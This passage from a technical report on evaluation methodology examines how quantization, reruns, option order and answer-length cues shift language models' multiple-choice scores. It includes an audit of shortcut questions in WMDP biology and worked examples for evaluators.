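Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so compression changes a larger share of those than of their right answers. Suppose a model got 600 of 1,000 questions right before compression, and its answers then changed at the same rates as Llama 2 70B's. It would lose 30 of its right answers (5.0%), and about 53 of its 400 wrong answers (13.2%) would change. If a third of those 53 became right, the model would gain about 18 right answers and its score would fall by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues found that the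 share that become right is usually above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If it were half, the score would fall by only about 0.4 points, even though 83 answers had changed.

Gains and losses in right answers tend to balance, but not always. One 8-bit method changed 36.4% of Yi 34B's right answers, and gains elsewhere are very unlikely to make up for that many. Small models are also more fragile. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) compared copies of Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, using letter scoring on 8,398 questions from MMLU and three similar sources. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and an 8-bit copy 49.5%, but the two gave different answers to 15.8% of the questions. A 4-bit copy scored 36.8% and differed from the 8-bit copy on 50.6% of the questions. A 3-bit copy did no better than guessing.

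The score can also hide smaller changes. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA, a model that reads images, 9,000 yes/no questions about them. Storing the model in 4 bits changed 265 answers, or 2.9%, but left its accuracy within 0.2 points of the 8-bit version's. The model's scores behind the unchanged answers also shifted, and by more in the 4-bit version.

Whether these flips matter depends on how the evaluator uses the answers. A release threshold applies to the total score, so flips that cancel out will not affect the decision. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the real use closely resembles the test, but they are concerned about other uses, particularly writing. When GPT-4 graded the models' replies in open-ended conversations, the same 4-bit method lowered Llama 2 70B's average grade from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10. This evidence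 is suggestive at most, because GPT-4's grades are noisy and some compressed versions of the smaller models got higher grades than the originals.

Changed answers matter more when a report discusses small groups of questions. If two answers to WMDP's 15 chemistry questions on avoiding detection change from right to wrong, the score for that group falls by 13 percentage points, while the overall chemistry score falls by half a point.

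### Predicting flips from total variation

The half-margin condition shows when a flip is possible, but not how many flips to expect. To measure how often flips occur, Felicio compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding the weights, setting some weights to zero, deleting layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each original and its copies on the same texts and recorded, at each token, the total variation distance between the original's and the copy's predictions and whether their top choices differed.

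The share of tokens that flipped was close to the average total variation distance. The ratio between the two had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. In a copy with an average distance of 0.02, about 2% of tokens would flip.

A simplified case shows why the ratio is near 1. Suppose only two options compete and the gap between their logits is g. A small change of size d in that gap moves an amount of probability equal to

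P(first) × P(second) × d

Suppose also that the gaps are spread evenly over all values from zero up, with r questions per unit of logit. The total probability moved is then r × d ÷ 2, because the area under the curve of P(first) × P(second) is exactly one half. An answer flips only if the gap is smaller than d, which is true of r × d questions, and the change is in the right direction, which happens about half the time. The number of flips is therefore also about r × d ÷ 2. Real models depart from both assumptions, but the departures shift the ratio in opposite directions and mostly cancel.

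Before testing new material, Felicio wrote down what the ratio should be. On computer code, it stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tried. In a second test, with three models from outside the original study, 37 of 38 copies that used real compression software stayed in the earlier range, though on code one model's median fell to 0.91. This is good evidence for a rule of thumb. It is no guarantee, since the only strict limit is much looser. For any cut-off h,

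flip rate ≤ share of items with a margin below h + 2 × average total variation distance ÷ h

If the average distance is 0.01 and a tenth of the items have a margin below 0.2, up to 20% of the answers could flip, while the rule of thumb predicts 1%.

Many compression reports instead give the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the original model's probabilities. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change, so a few large shifts can dominate the average. Within one model and one set of texts, KL divergence ranked copies by flip rate almost perfectly. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had the higher flip rate in 10.8% of pairs, while the copy with the lower total variation did in 1.3%.

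Felicio's flips are changes in the next token of running text, but Khan and Tiwari tested the rule on choices among options. For Laya with rounded weights, the ratio was 0.92 on questions like its training data. On 800 questions from MMLU and two other public benchmarks, the median ratio over all kinds of compression was 1.75. The model was near chance on those questions, so many of its margins must have been tiny. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of choices on the familiar questions and 21.4% on the unfamiliar ones. An evaluator who estimates flips from easy questions is therefore likely to underestimate them on hard ones.

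Predicting which answers will change works better than predicting how many. In Khan and Tiwari's experiment, for a randomly chosen pair of one flipped and one unflipped question, the flipped one had the smaller original margin about 91% of the time. Sorting questions by top margin is therefore an easy way to find the answers most likely to change. Some margins may be small because the question itself is faulty, for example because its key is wrong.

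The flip rate doesn't show whether a model has become better or worse. Felicio compared two ways of setting weights to zero in Gemma 3 4B. They changed the model's predictions by similar amounts and produced nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered its score on school mathematics by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

### Flips without any change to the model

A model can give different answers even when nobody has altered it. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may change when a server processes several requests together (batching) instead of one at a time, or when a different program runs the model. An evaluator who compares a model with its compressed copy will also count these changed answers and may wrongly attribute them to the compression.

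Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured each cause separately. They used two models built to choose among fixed options, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion, and 2,400 questions, 200 from each of 12 public tasks. The table gives the number of answers that changed. Rows that cover two comparisons give a range.

| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
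|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit model | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit model | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit model | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Program running the 16-bit model | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Compression to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Compression to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

llama.cpp and vLLM are programs for running models. Each restart used a new server with identical settings. The vLLM restarts also include some differences in how requests were batched, because the server was handling up to 16 at a time.

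To isolate the effect of compression, Blagojevich and Sunderland subtract the background flip rate from the compressed copy's flip rate on the same questions. For the 9B model in vLLM, compression to 4 bits changed 5.79% of answers, and restarting the 4-bit copy changed 0.83%. The difference is 4.96 percentage points (95% interval 4.00 to 5.96), so compression clearly had an effect of its own. The mildest 8-bit method changed 21 of the 9B model's answers in llama.cpp, where restarts changed none, so its effect is also real compared with that background. It was about as small as the effect of restarting the 4-bit copy in vLLM, which changed 20 answers.

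Subtracting one rate from the other cannot show which flips compression caused. The effects of changing the program and changing the precision can also cancel each other. One 8-bit copy of the 9B model differed from the 16-bit original on 51 answers when both ran in vLLM, but on only 47 when the original ran in another program.

One rerun is too few to measure the background, meaning the number of answers that change when the same model is run again. When Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the 27B model's 4-bit copy a third time, the second and third runs differed on 4 answers, while each differed from the first on 22. If they had compared only the last two runs, they would have estimated the background at 4 answers, when it could be as many as 22. They couldn't establish why the first run was different.

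These figures come from one type of computer and two related models. Other set-ups behave differently, so a background rate measured on someone else's computer is of little use. Khan and Tiwari reran Laya with other batch sizes and question orders, and none of its 2,294 answers changed. But Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Pape, Evertz and Schönherr in which changing only the program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

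Blagojevich and Sunderland also give the clearest case of many answers flipping while the score barely changes. On the full set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit copy of the 27B model answered 1,000 differently from the original. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong option to another. The net loss was six questions, or 0.02 points.

### Why scores are hard to forecast from smaller models

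Before training a large model, developers want to know whether it is likely to cross a risk threshold. One way to predict this is to test a series of smaller models and extend the trend. This works less well for multiple-choice tests than one might expect, again because of how probability shifts among the options.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They took five families of models, each with versions at many stages or sizes, and ran them on 12 benchmarks. For every question, they calculated how closely the score followed the amount of computation used in training. A correlation of 1 means that the score always rises when computation does. They repeated this for successive steps in the calculation of accuracy:

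1. The probability of the correct option, out of everything the model could have written.
2. The probability of the correct option as a share of the total for the listed options.
3. Accuracy, which is 1 if the correct option has the largest share and 0 otherwise.

On the harder part of ARC, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. Only 40% did at the second step, and accuracy was even less predictable. The same order held in most of the paper's comparisons across the other benchmarks and model families.

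The loss at the second step comes from the probabilities of the wrong options. In the earlier question about the liquid with the lowest boiling point, a small model might give acetone, the correct answer, a probability of 0.02 and ethanol 0.01. A larger model might give acetone 0.04 and ethanol 0.05, perhaps because it has learned that the answer should be a light solvent but not yet which one. Acetone's probability has doubled, but its share of the two has fallen from 67% to 44%, so the larger model gets the question wrong where the small one got it right. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting ethanol's probability as well as acetone's.

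Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a smoother score, the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for each wrong one). It was about as hard to predict as the correct option's share of the probability, because both depend on the probabilities of the same wrong options. They suggest that modelling how those probabilities change with computation might make forecasts possible, but they did not show that it does.

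The models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters, and later ones may follow smoother trends. Still, a developer who wants early warning should record the probability of the correct option for every question, since it tracks training computation more closely than accuracy does. A forecast of the score itself should have a wide margin of error, especially if the smaller models score close to chance.

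### Measuring flips on a capability test

None of the experiments above used questions written to test hazardous knowledge. Dutta and colleagues, Khan and T, and Schaeffer and colleagues used general benchmarks. Blagojevich and Sunderland used public tasks such as sorting bank customers' requests, along with MMLU. The half-margin condition is mathematics and applies to any question, but the flip rates may not carry over to a test such as WMDP. Rates on hard, specialised questions could well be higher, given how much more often Laya's answers changed on unfamiliar material. An evaluator can find out with a few extra runs:

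1. Fix the questions, the prompt, the scoring rule and the order of the options, since reordering can cause flips of its own. Save every option's probability at a temperature of 1.
2. Run the unaltered model at least three times, restarting the server each time and using the same batch settings as in the real test. Count the answers that differ between each pair of runs. Do the same with the altered version, and take the largest count as the background.
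3. Run both versions in the same program and on the same type of computer, and match their answers question by question.
4. Sort the flips into right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong.
5. Subtract the background rate from the flip rate. For a margin of error, draw random sets of questions from the test, with replacement, and recalculate the difference each time.
6. List the flips by original top margin and read the output for any with a large one.

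Suppose an evaluator does this for a model and its 4-bit copy on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions. The original gets 253 right, or 62.0%. Two runs of the same version never differ on more than 3 answers, but the 4-bit copy differs from the original on 29.

| Comparison | All flips | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest difference between reruns | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
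| 4-bit copy against original | 29 | 11 | 9 | 9 | −2 |

Subtracting the 0.7% background rate from the 7.1% flip rate leaves 6.4 percentage points attributable to compression. The compressed copy scores 61.5%, two questions lower than the original. If the developer's threshold for further testing is 50%, both versions are above it, so the flips don't affect the decision. If the threshold is 62%, only the original is above it, but the two-question gap is much smaller than the sampling error on a test of this size, so it would be a mistake to treat the copy as safer.

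When a model reasons before answering, drawing tokens at random usually raises the background rate of answer flips, so the evaluator can ask each question several times and compare the most frequent answers. If the developer provides only text and not probabilities, the evaluator can still count flips and roughly estimate each letter's probability from the share of runs that give it.

Rounding is unlikely to explain flips in answers that had a large original margin. If the margin was 0.80, at least 0.40 of the probability must have moved. Blagojevich and Sunderland's 8-bit copies of the 27B model changed none of the 19,233 answers in which the original was at least 90% confident, and the two 4-bit copies changed 4 and 28 of them. Several such flips in a test of 408 questions would more likely mean that the two versions received different prompts or that the program looked up the wrong token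 for a letter. The evaluator should rule out those errors before attributing the change to the model.

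## Reordering and relabelling the options

Changing only the order of the options can alter a model's answers. Many models tend to favour an option for its position or letter, regardless of its content. This tendency, called order bias, can raise or lower a score without any difference in what the model knows.

### How the placement of the keys changes a score

Suppose a model knows no chemistry and answers B to every question. On a 400-question test where each of the four letters is the correct answer 100 times, it scores 25%. If B is correct 160 times and each other letter 80 times, it scores 40%. Correcting 40% for guessing gives 20%, as if the model knew a fifth of the answers.

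A more realistic model knows 60% of the answers, wherever they appear, and picks B for the rest. It scores 70% if the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, 76% if 40% of them are at B, and 64% if only 10% are. An evaluator should therefore count the correct answers at each letter before running a test. An even spread prevents the model from scoring higher by picking B than by guessing at random, but a strong preference for B can still make it miss questions it would otherwise get right.

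### Preference for a letter or for a position

In an ordinary question, A always comes first, so a model that often answers A may favour either the letter or the first place. An evaluator can separate the two by putting the letters out of order:

| Place in the list | Letter | Option |
|---|---|---|
| First | C | Water |
| Second | A | Ethanol |
| Third | D | Acetone |
| Fourth | B | Glycerol |

A preference for the letter A now favours ethanol, while a preference for the first place favours water.

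Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used this test on 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They calculated accuracy separately for questions with the correct answer at A, B, C and D, then took the standard deviation of the four figures, which is zero for a model that does equally well at every letter. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with the usual layout, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 with no letters. If the model had mainly favoured a place in the list, shuffling the letters should have evened out the four figures. It barely did, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letters were the main cause of the uneven accuracy.

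Other models fit this explanation less well. Llama 2 70B's figure rose from 4.1 to 4.9 without letters. Removing the letters also changes the scoring rule, since the model has to write out an option or the program has to compare the probabilities of whole options. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the letters.

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test on 11 models and found it inconclusive because the change in bias varied widely between models. They also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, and the models still favoured some symbols over others. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, changed the letters and the order separately. On computer security questions, new letters changed 54% of Llama 2 7B's answers and a new order changed 69%. On college physics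 questions, new letters changed 69% and a new order changed 47%. The model scored below 40% on both subjects, so many of these answers were probably close to guesses.

Models seem to prefer both certain letters and certain positions, and the relative strength of these preferences varies with the model and the subject. Most evaluators don't need to separate the two, because moving an option while keeping the letters in order changes its letter and position together. Averaging over a suitable set of orders can therefore offset both preferences.

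### How far scores moved in the early studies

Zheng et al. and Alzahrani et al. each moved the correct answer to the same letter in every MMLU question and measured accuracy again, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Study | Original order | All keys at A | At B | At C | At D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | Zheng and colleagues | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
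| gpt-3.5-turbo | Zheng and colleagues | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Zheng and colleagues | 64.0% | 61.5% | 68.6% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 65.4% | 56.5% | 67.4% | 69.9% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 41.8% | 66.4% | 30.4% | 36.3% | 23.4% |
| Yi 6B | Alzahrani and colleagues | 61.1% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 63.1% |

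Llama 2 7B scored 25 points higher when every correct answer was at A, and below chance when every correct answer was at D. Llama 2 70B did best with the correct answers at B in one study and at C in the other. Letter preferences measured in one study therefore don't reliably carry over to another, even for the same model and benchmark.

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions, using the answer keys to find the option orders that gave the best and worst results. On high school chemistry, GPT-4 scored 71.9% with the original order, 48.3% in the worst case and 90.1% in the best. A random shuffle would normally change the score much less, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

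Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that reordering the options changes a model's answer when the model is unsure between its top choices and also favours certain positions. This fits the pattern for compression, where answers were most likely to flip when the model's first choice was only slightly ahead of its second. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, which suggests that the questions themselves were part of the cause.

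Reordering the options can also change how models rank. Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes of format, including the placement of the keys, moved some of their 11 models by up to eight places. In a simpler test, they randomly shuffled the options in three MMLU subjects. Five models changed rank, and Yi 6B fell from third to ninth as its score dropped from 41.3% to 33.0%. Several of the others were within a point of each other, so small changes were enough to reorder them. This is a concern for arguments like Reflection AI's, which compare a new model's score with those of models already available.

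Before shuffling, Alzahrani and colleagues checked the three subjects by hand and rewrote options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B". "Both A and B" can become wrong when the options move, so anyone who reorders a test needs to do the same.

### How often answers change and where they go

Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured order bias in 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. They used cyclic orders, which are made by repeatedly moving the last option to the front. A question with four options has four cyclic orders, and across them each option appears once at each letter.

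They calculated a flip rate and a positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's chosen option changes in at least one of the orders. The positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters, using the standard deviation of the letters' shares. The product of the two equals the standard deviation of the letters' shares across all the answers, a common measure of bias.

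The formula works because a model that sticks to one option follows it through all four letters, giving one answer at A, one at B, one at C and one at D. Only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven. Two invented models, each with 100 questions in four orders, show what the combined measure hides:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 60% |
| Share of A among the answers to flipped questions | 100% | 50% |
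| Positional skew | 0.433 | 0.144 |
| Share of A among all 400 answers | 40% | 40% |
| Standard deviation over all answers | 0.087 | 0.087 |

Both models pick each of B, C and D 20% of the time. Model X always picks A on a few questions, while Model Y changes its answer on most questions, but the combined measure is the same for both.

Models that scored higher flipped less often. Across all pairs of model and benchmark, the rank correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.95. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because at least one of the model's four answers to a flipped question must be wrong, so at 90% accuracy at most 40% of questions can flip. But this limit has no effect at 75% accuracy or below, and the correlation among four-option tests in that range was still −0.88. Skew correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at −0.33.

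A model's uncertainty helps predict which of its answers will flip. In a random pair of one flipped and one stable question, the flipped one had the smaller gap between the model's top two options about 85% of the time in a typical case. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024), which tested all six orders of three options, also found that order mattered less on questions the models got right. Llama 3 70B gave the same answer in every order on 90% of the questions, and Yi 34B did so on 49%.

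### Comparing reordering with repetition

A closed model that returns only text may answer the same prompt differently the second time, so if its answer changes after the options are reordered, the new order may not be the cause.

To check this, Ok and colleagues gave three closed models 535 MMLU questions with the options in each of the four cyclic orders, asking for a one-letter reply. They then asked the questions in the original order a second time. Each comparison in the table is between two calls. The reordering column averages three comparisons, each between the original order and one of the others.

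| Model | Answers that differed when repeated | Answers that differed when reordered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

For two of the three models, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question in the same order. Only gpt-6-luna showed a clear extra effect, of about 4 percentage points. Without the repeated questions, an evaluator could have attributed all of gpt-5.6-terra's changed answers to order bias, when most or all may have been random variation.

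The flip rate and the repeat rate must also come from the same number of calls to be compared fairly, because more calls give the answers more chances to differ. gpt-6.1-sol's flip rate over all four orders was 3.6%, about twice its repeat rate of 1.7%, but the flip rate came from four calls and the repeat rate from two.

This small test covers only five subjects, so it can't show exactly how many answers depend on order. It suggests that order affects some recent models less than the large shifts of 2023 would imply. Other models may still have a strong order bias, so evaluators need to measure it for the model they are testing.

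### Remedies and their costs

Telling a model to ignore the order of the options does little to reduce its bias. When Zheng and colleagues told gpt-3.5-turbo that the options were in random order and to consider them fairly, its bias rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. The methods below change the test or the calculation instead. The second-to-last column shows each method applied to the 408 WMDP chemistry questions.

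| Method | Runs per question | Runs for 408 questions | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 orders | 24 | 9,792 | Averages out letter and position preferences |
| Four cyclic orders | 4 | 1,632 | Up 4.9 points on MMLU when combined into one answer |
| One order and its reverse | 2 | 816 | Up 2.8 points on average over several benchmarks |
| Letter-preference correction | About 1.15 | About 470 | Up 1.2 points on MMLU |
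| Correct in all four cyclic orders | Up to 4 | Up to 1,632 | Stays the same or falls, sometimes steeply |

The gains for cyclic orders and letter-preference correction are averages over the 20 models Zheng and colleagues tested. The gain for reversal comes from Ok and colleagues, who used newer models, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

An evaluator can present a four-option question in all 24 orders, or in just four cyclic orders that put each option in each position once. The evaluator can then score each order separately and average the scores. A model that always answers B gets exactly 25% this way, wherever the correct answers were originally, because each correct answer is at B in a quarter of the orders. Alternatively, the evaluator can average each option's probability over the orders and choose the option with the highest average. This often raises the score, since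 the model's position preferences partly cancel and the orders work somewhat like a vote. With four cyclic orders, Llama 7B rose from 33.7% to 43.5% on MMLU, while gpt-3.5-turbo, a stronger model, rose only from 67.2% to 69.8%.

Four cyclic orders put each option under each letter once, but they miss some answers that change with the order. Ok and colleagues tested a set of models with all 24 orders and found an average flip rate of 37.7% across the cyclic orders and 47.2% across all of them. The models' results ranked almost identically either way, so the extra 20 runs per question are rarely worthwhile.

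**Letter-preference correction.** Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, estimates how much a model favours each letter and removes that preference. It assumes that

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option at that letter

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The evaluator runs about 5% of the questions in all four cyclic orders and averages the logarithm of each letter's probability. Every option has stood at every letter once, so the options add the same amount to each letter's average, and any remaining differences come from the letters. Softmax turns the averages into preferences, and the evaluator takes their mean over the sampled questions. The method doesn't need the answer keys.

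On each remaining question, the program divides every letter's probability by the estimated preference, which is the same as subtracting its logarithm:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Estimated preference | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Probability ÷ preference | 1.13 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Corrected probability | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

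The answer changes from A to B. On WMDP chemistry, 5% is about 20 questions, so a larger sample would be safer. The method needs many more queries when the model's probabilities aren't available. For gpt-3.5-turbo, Zheng and colleagues estimated the probabilities by drawing 100 answers per prompt.

In Ok and colleagues' experiments, this correction reduced the gap between the best and worst letters for the correct answer from 16.7 points to 9.6, but hardly changed the flip rate. The ranking of two models still depended on the order of the options in 15.4% of pairs, the same as before.

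Multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order cut that gap to 8.2 points and the share of unstable pairs to 10.6%. This cancels a steady preference for early letters over late ones, but not a preference for A and D over B and C, because reversal swaps A with D and B with C. It also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points, more than the 2.8 points it added to accuracy.

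Ok and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues that counts a question as right only if the model answers it correctly both in the original order and after a shuffle. If the answer must be correct in all four cyclic orders, a model that always answers B scores zero and random guessing scores 0.4% (one quarter to the fourth power), so the usual correction for guessing no longer applies.

This rule also penalises random variation. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time, regardless of order, will get all four calls right only 81% of the time. The rule suits a claim that a model reliably has some knowledge, but it is a bad choice for ruling out a dangerous capability, because it can hide knowledge that the model shows in three orders out of four. The combined answer from four orders is usually a better guide for that purpose.

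For a closed model, an evaluator can run each of the four cyclic orders twice, which takes 3,264 calls for the chemistry questions. Suppose two calls with the options in the same order disagree on 6% of questions. If calls with different orders disagree on 7%, there is little order bias to correct, and the average score is enough. If they disagree on 20%, order is changing many answers, and the evaluator should report the score for each order as well as the average.

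## Checking whether length or wording gives the answer away

Averaging over several orders of the options cancels a preference for a letter or position, but not a preference for long options, because reordering the options doesn't change their length. Preferring long options helps on WMDP's biology questions, where a program that always picks the longest option scores 46%.

### Why the right answer tends to be longer

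A distractor only has to be wrong, but the key has to survive objections from anyone who knows the subject. Writers protect it by adding conditions and detail, as in this question:

> Why does acetone boil at a lower temperature than ethanol?
>
> A. Its molecules are lighter
> B. Its molecules, unlike those of ethanol, cannot form hydrogen bonds with one another
> C. It contains no oxygen
> D. It is more acidic

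Someone who has never studied chemistry could guess B from its length and precision. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, say that both novice and experienced writers make this mistake while trying to make the correct response indisputable. They reviewed 1,682 multiple-choice questions by teachers at a veterinary college and flagged 347 (20.6%) because the longest response was correct.

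That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the questions had four or five options, so the correct one would be the longest in about 23% of them by chance. The raters may have flagged only the correct options that stood out, in which case the true share is higher. A 1982 study by Thomas Mentzer, summarised in Training magazine's *Writing Effective Multiple-Choice Questions*, is better evidence of a general habit. In 17 of the 35 files of test questions that Mentzer analysed, the longest option was correct disproportionately often.

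It is less clear whether students benefit from this. Casu and García-García (2019), in *Differential Length and Overlap with the Stem in Multiple-Choice Item Options*, gave 55 psychology students an 18-question test. Nine of the questions had a second version, which added at least five uninformative words to the correct answer. Six of the nine were easier in the longer version, but the difference was statistically significant for only three. They also cite a 1997 meta-analysis that found questions were easier when the correct answer was longer, and a 2009 study that found no difference.

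In *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, students averaged 66.2% on questions where the longest choice was correct and 61.9% on the others. This was one of ten flaws the study tested, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). *Evaluating single-best-answer questions in dental materials education* found that option length had little to do with how well a question separated strong students from weak ones. It recommends using length to flag questions for review, which seems about right for exams that people take.

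Language models may follow such a cue more consistently than students do. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text and found a preference for long options across models and datasets. The researchers examined one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 200 questions about photographs of birds in which the correct answer was short and a wrong option was long. The preference for the long option appeared around the model's 14th layer, well before the 24th, where its answer typically became fixed. They take this as evidence that the model learned during training to treat length as a sign of a correct answer. This preference can therefore also lower a model's score on questions where the correct answer is short.

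### The audit of WMDP's biology questions

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied whether removing certain documents from a model's training data can keep it ignorant of hazardous biology. They needed a test that a model couldn't pass by clever guessing, so they first checked WMDP's 1,273 biology questions.

The 46% for the longest option came from that check. After the usual correction for guessing, it becomes (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75, or 28%. A person who knows no biology and always picks the longest option would appear to know more than a quarter of the answers.

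O'Brien and colleagues then gave three language models the answer options without the questions. A model's choices-only accuracy is the share of questions it gets right this way.

| Model | Choices-only accuracy | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.67% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 51.38% | 35% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 50.12% | 33% |

These scores are high for a test with its questions removed. The best is above the 52.79% that a smaller model trained by O'Brien and colleagues scored with the questions included. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the published benchmark, since its training data reportedly ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

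All three models were right on the same 405 questions, 31.8% of the total. If their successes had been independent, all three would have been right on about 179 questions (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273). The excess suggests that the same questions give away their answers to different models. O'Brien and colleagues called the 405 "shortcut questions", meaning that models can answer them from the options alone, and the remaining 868 the "robust subset".

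The subset is only relatively "robust", because a question stayed in if any one of the three models missed it, even if the other two got it right. Subtracting the 405 from Llama 3.3's total shows that it answered about 291 of the 868 correctly without seeing the questions, or 34%, which is still above chance.

Cues affect how a total score should be interpreted. If a model picks the longest option whenever it doesn't know the answer, its chance of guessing right is 0.46 instead of 0.25, provided the longest option is right as often on those questions as on the whole test. Using 0.46 in the correction for guessing lowers the corrected figure for Zephyr-7B's original biology score of 63.7% from 52% to 33%. Zephyr probably didn't follow the rule on every question it was unsure of, so 33% is best treated as a low estimate.

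The same formula shows that cues shrink the differences between models' scores. If one model knows 10 percentage points more of the answers than another, the gap in their scores is 7.5 points when both guess blindly and 5.4 points when both use length to guess. An evaluator who argues from close scores that a new model knows no more than existing ones should allow for this.

### Whether shortcut questions measure any knowledge

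The main experiment in *Deep Ignorance* provides a way to check whether the 405 shortcut questions measure only test-taking skill, because it compares models that differ in how much biology they had the chance to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on the full data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 related to hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. For the "weak filter" model, they used the same filter in the main stage but a milder one in the final stage, where a second program checked the flagged documents and kept many of them. Neither filter noticeably harmed performance on general tests.

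| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 73.33% | 43.20% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 56.79% | 33.87% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 49.14% | 34.68% |

Strongly filtering biology out of the training data cut scores by 24 points on the shortcut questions, compared with 9 points on the robust questions. If models answered the shortcut questions from cues alone, filtering should have left those scores almost unchanged, so these questions must measure some knowledge.

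The shortcut questions aren't necessarily better than the robust ones at measuring the effect of filtering, since the unfiltered model scored much higher on them and had more room to drop. After correction for guessing, both scores roughly halved under strong filtering, from 64% to 32% on the shortcut questions and from 24% to 13% on the robust ones.

Filtering may have removed the model's skill at multiple-choice tests along with its knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested part of this possibility by training the unfiltered and weak-filter models further on 98,764 multiple-choice documents, after removing anything on the blocked topics. Both models gained about 2 points on the robust questions and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

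A model may need some familiarity with biological language before it can use the cues in a biology question. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, and the scores often went up. They speculate that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit cues in the test. If that is right, some of the 24 points may have been lost because filtering made the models worse at recognising what a correct biology answer looks like.

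Another result suggests that multiple-choice scores can rise without new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a change to a model's internal signals that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same change during the test. This raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but it didn't help when the prompt left out the list of options. The researchers suspect the change had switched on general tactics for multiple-choice questions.

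The strong-filter row of the table gives a total of 39.91%, but weighting its two subsets by their number of questions gives 39.28%, a difference of about eight questions. In the other two rows, the same calculation matches the stated total to two decimal places. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument, but anyone who reuses these figures should recalculate them from the raw answers.

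### Why removing shortcut questions lowers scores by itself

The unfiltered model's score drops from 52.8% on the full set to 43.2% on the robust subset. Some of this 9.6-point drop would happen even in a test with no cues, so it doesn't measure how much cues inflated the score.

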